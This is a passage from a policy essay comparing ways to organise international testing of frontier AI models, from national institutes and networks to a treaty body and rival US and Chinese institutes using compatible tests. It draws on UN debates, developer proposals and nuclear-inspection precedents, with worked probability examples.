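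The American and Chinese governments disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted developing countries to have more say and the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

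At the meeting, the company heads' views were closer to those of the September signatories than to Kratsios's. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarises the company heads' proposals in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the strongest models and check that others keep their commitments. Amodei also wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for serious incidents, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
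- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, faster reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, and more use of open-source tools.

National institutes could carry out most of this without a new organisation. At other times, some developers have called for new international bodies. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems and require audits. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar agency to monitor unsafe projects, a joint research centre like the European physics laboratory CERN, and a "technical UN" above both.

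Developers have their own reasons to favor a common test. Taking one test costs them less than taking ten, and large companies can follow detailed rules more easily than small ones. Delangue's company also benefits when more people use open models. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but a foreign government would want to know how much of a common test the developers had written.

By November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and for credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 9 November, governments, researchers and companies pledged in Paris to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Such a pledge does little to settle whose test results anyone will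 accept.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and it was established in Shanghai a year later. China said its aims were to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gaps between rich and poor countries, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. The coordination aim overlaps with the work of the Network, but the organization's aims are much wider than testing models.

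According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu told the Security Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and that more countries were welcome to join. In the same speech, Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides. China could reasonably say this of the Network, since China has never been a member.

An open invitation would help the organisation meet the WTO's principle of openness, on which the Network does badly. But Brazil's government, for example, would also ask who appoints the staff, who pays them and whether Chinese developers could delay a report. The organisation could best show its independence by reporting a serious fault in a Chinese model.

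China calls for the UN to lead while building an organisation on its own territory. The United States resists a UN role and prefers voluntary agreements between its own center and developers. Each backs the forums where it has the most influence, much as Drezner's account of powerful states would predict. Smaller countries can gain from this competition if the two sides have to attract them with better access or a larger role.

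### Staff, access and speed

Most of the experts a treaty body would need already work for governments or developers. The body could borrow staff from national institutes, but a borrowed British engineer expects to return to a British ministry. A foreign government that distrusts that ministry may also distrust the engineer, even while the engineer works for the treaty body.

Getting access to models would be even harder. An international laboratory would find it easier to examine China's open-weight models than America's closed ones, unless American companies cooperated and their government let them. The Commerce Department, which used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, could presumably use similar powers to keep a model's weights from a laboratory in Geneva. Without access to American models, a body with 190 members would end up publishing mostly about Chinese ones,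 as CAISI does.

International bodies are often criticized as slow, and the Global Dialogue has been. Governments adopted its terms of reference in August 2025, met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and will not meet again until May 2027. Developers will have replaced their leading models several times between those two sessions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces this slowness to the inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

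International measurement work can move faster than diplomacy. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face about two months later, as the General Assembly opened. It could publish that quickly because governments had agreed on its mandate beforehand and did not negotiate over each paper.

The rule for releasing results therefore matters. Suppose a body has 15 members, and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to stop a given report. If any member can block it, only about 21% of reports will be published (0.9¹⁵), and those that embarrass nobody will be the most likely to get through. If the director can publish without asking the members, every report can be published, though the members may later retaliate against the director, as they did against Bustani.

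### What inspection rights add

The IAEA, a treaty body, has inspection powers that a voluntary network lacks. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but analysis of samples taken by inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused them access to two suspected waste sites. Inspectors would probably never have obtained the samples under a voluntary arrangement, and even the refusal was informative to other governments because North Korea had promised to allow inspections.

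The agency has also contradicted its most powerful member. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Many governments believed him, but his report did not stop the United States and Britain, which had decided to act and invaded two weeks later. Their own searches afterwards found no such programme.

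The nuclear inspection system does not fit AI well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the inspections it requires of other members. A similar treaty for AI would exempt the United States and China, whose companies make most of the models that need testing. AI models are also harder to track than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in a container, because a company can copy a model's weights in minutes and run the copy elsewhere. A right to inspect would still be useful, because evaluators could examine the version that customers use and read test logs the developer might prefer to keep private. But it would have to bind the leading powers, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would not sign.

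### The case for a network

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports most of the September call but doubts that a new central institution is needed. Komaitis points out that no single body governs the internet. One group writes technical standards, regional registries hand out address numbers, and ICANN coordinates domain names.

Komaitis wants countries to build evaluation capacity near the places where people use AI, and then connect it. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a language problem that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Internet security developed in a similar way. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, organisations set up their own emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them. For a network of AI institutes to work, its members would need common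 standards, safe ways to share sensitive information, accreditation, and controlled access to models.

A network deals with the shortage of local knowledge better than one central laboratory would, and it makes a single institute's mistake or bias easier to detect if others can repeat the test. But a network with no headquarters can still depend partly on one country, as Komaitis's examples did. The US Commerce Department held a contract over ICANN's central functions until 2016, and FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls.

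Komaitis also concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. A small university could run its own part of the internet, but it cannot test a closed model unless the developer agrees. The Network's joint tests had the same weakness. Singapore and Britain ran the models in all three tests, while Kenya ran them in none.

### Three forms compared

The table compares a network like the one Komaitis describes with national institutes that accept each other's results through separate agreements, and with a treaty body that employs its own testers.

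| | National institutes with mutual recognition | Network of institutes | Treaty body with its own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Good for a few institutes that developers favour | Uneven, unless members agree to share access | Potentially the best, if the treaty gives inspection rights and the United States and China accept it |
| Speed | Fast tests, but agreements on recognition can take many years | Fast tests and fairly quick guidance | Years to set up, then fast if staff can publish without a vote |
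| Expertise | Deepest in a few states, including secret knowledge of weapons | Spread widely but unevenly, with good knowledge of local languages | Has to hire or borrow it, and governments may withhold secrets |
| Breadth of membership | Narrow, because each pair must negotiate | Ten members now, and easy to widen if they want to | Could include nearly every country |
| Exposure to one state | High for each institute | Moderate, through whoever leads the tests and writes first drafts | Lower on paper, but the largest funder and the states that control access have influence |

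An evaluation body's form limits what it can do. A network cannot compel a developer to open its laboratory, for example, and a national institute cannot give a foreign government such as India's a vote. Within those limits, a body's rules can matter more to its credibility than its form. A treaty body whose board edits reports could be less credible than a national institute that must publish everything within 90 days. A country could also see a network that lets it lead a test as a non-member as more neutral than a UN agency where it has one vote in 190.

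The three forms can also be combined. The OPCW sends samples to designated national laboratories, so a treaty body can use national expertise without giving any one state control of the result. An AI version could start as a small office that chooses which models to test, assigns at least two institutes from different alliances to test them, and publishes their reports. It would need far fewer scientists than a full laboratory, and the US government might tolerate it more easily than an agency with inspectors.

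### Rival bodies with common methods

If no shared institution is possible, the United States and China could still use compatible methods. They did this with satellite navigation in 2017, when their officials agreed to make civilian signals from the American GPS and China's BeiDou compatible and interoperable. Each country kept its own satellites, and an ordinary phone in Jakarta can now use both systems.

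Compatible tests would help a neutral ministry because American and Chinese institutes have opposite biases. Suppose one institute from each country tests a Chinese model. Each has an even chance of acting for its state, in which case the American institute always reports "unsafe" and the Chinese one always reports "safe". An institute that isn't acting for its state reports honestly and is right 90% of the time. If the two decide separately whether to act for their states, a reader who starts at even odds that the model is safe can expect the following.

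| American report | Chinese report | Share of cases | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% | 94% |
| Safe | Safe | 23% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 52% | 50% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 2% | 50% |

When the rivals agree, they are right 94% of the time, even though the reader gives each only a 50% chance of being honest. Two allied institutes with the same bias and the same chance of honesty would raise belief in a warning only to 75%. But the rivals contradict each other in more than half of cases, and the ministry then learns nothing. It could reserve its own money for testing those models, or ask Singapore to test them.

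This works only if both institutes measure the same thing. They could begin with two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and each write 400 tasks. Both would then run all 800 tasks on both models and exchange sealed results through a third country.

Suppose the American model leads by 12 points on the American tasks, 60% to 48%, and trails by two on the Chinese tasks, 50% to 52%. The gap differs by 14 points depending on who wrote the questions. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A third country would then have reason not to base a decision on either set alone, though the comparison would not show which side's tasks were slanted or whether they merely tested different skills.

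Some signs suggest that the two governments would consider technical cooperation of this kind. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, and Fu complained at the Security Council that rival groups would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. Tests of agent hijacking, which need no secret expertise, would be a sensible place to start.

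Political content is a much less promising subject. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while CAISI has treated agreement with Chinese party talking points as a fault. Evaluators could use a common method to count how often a model repeats a given claim, but the two governments would still disagree about whether a high count was good or bad.
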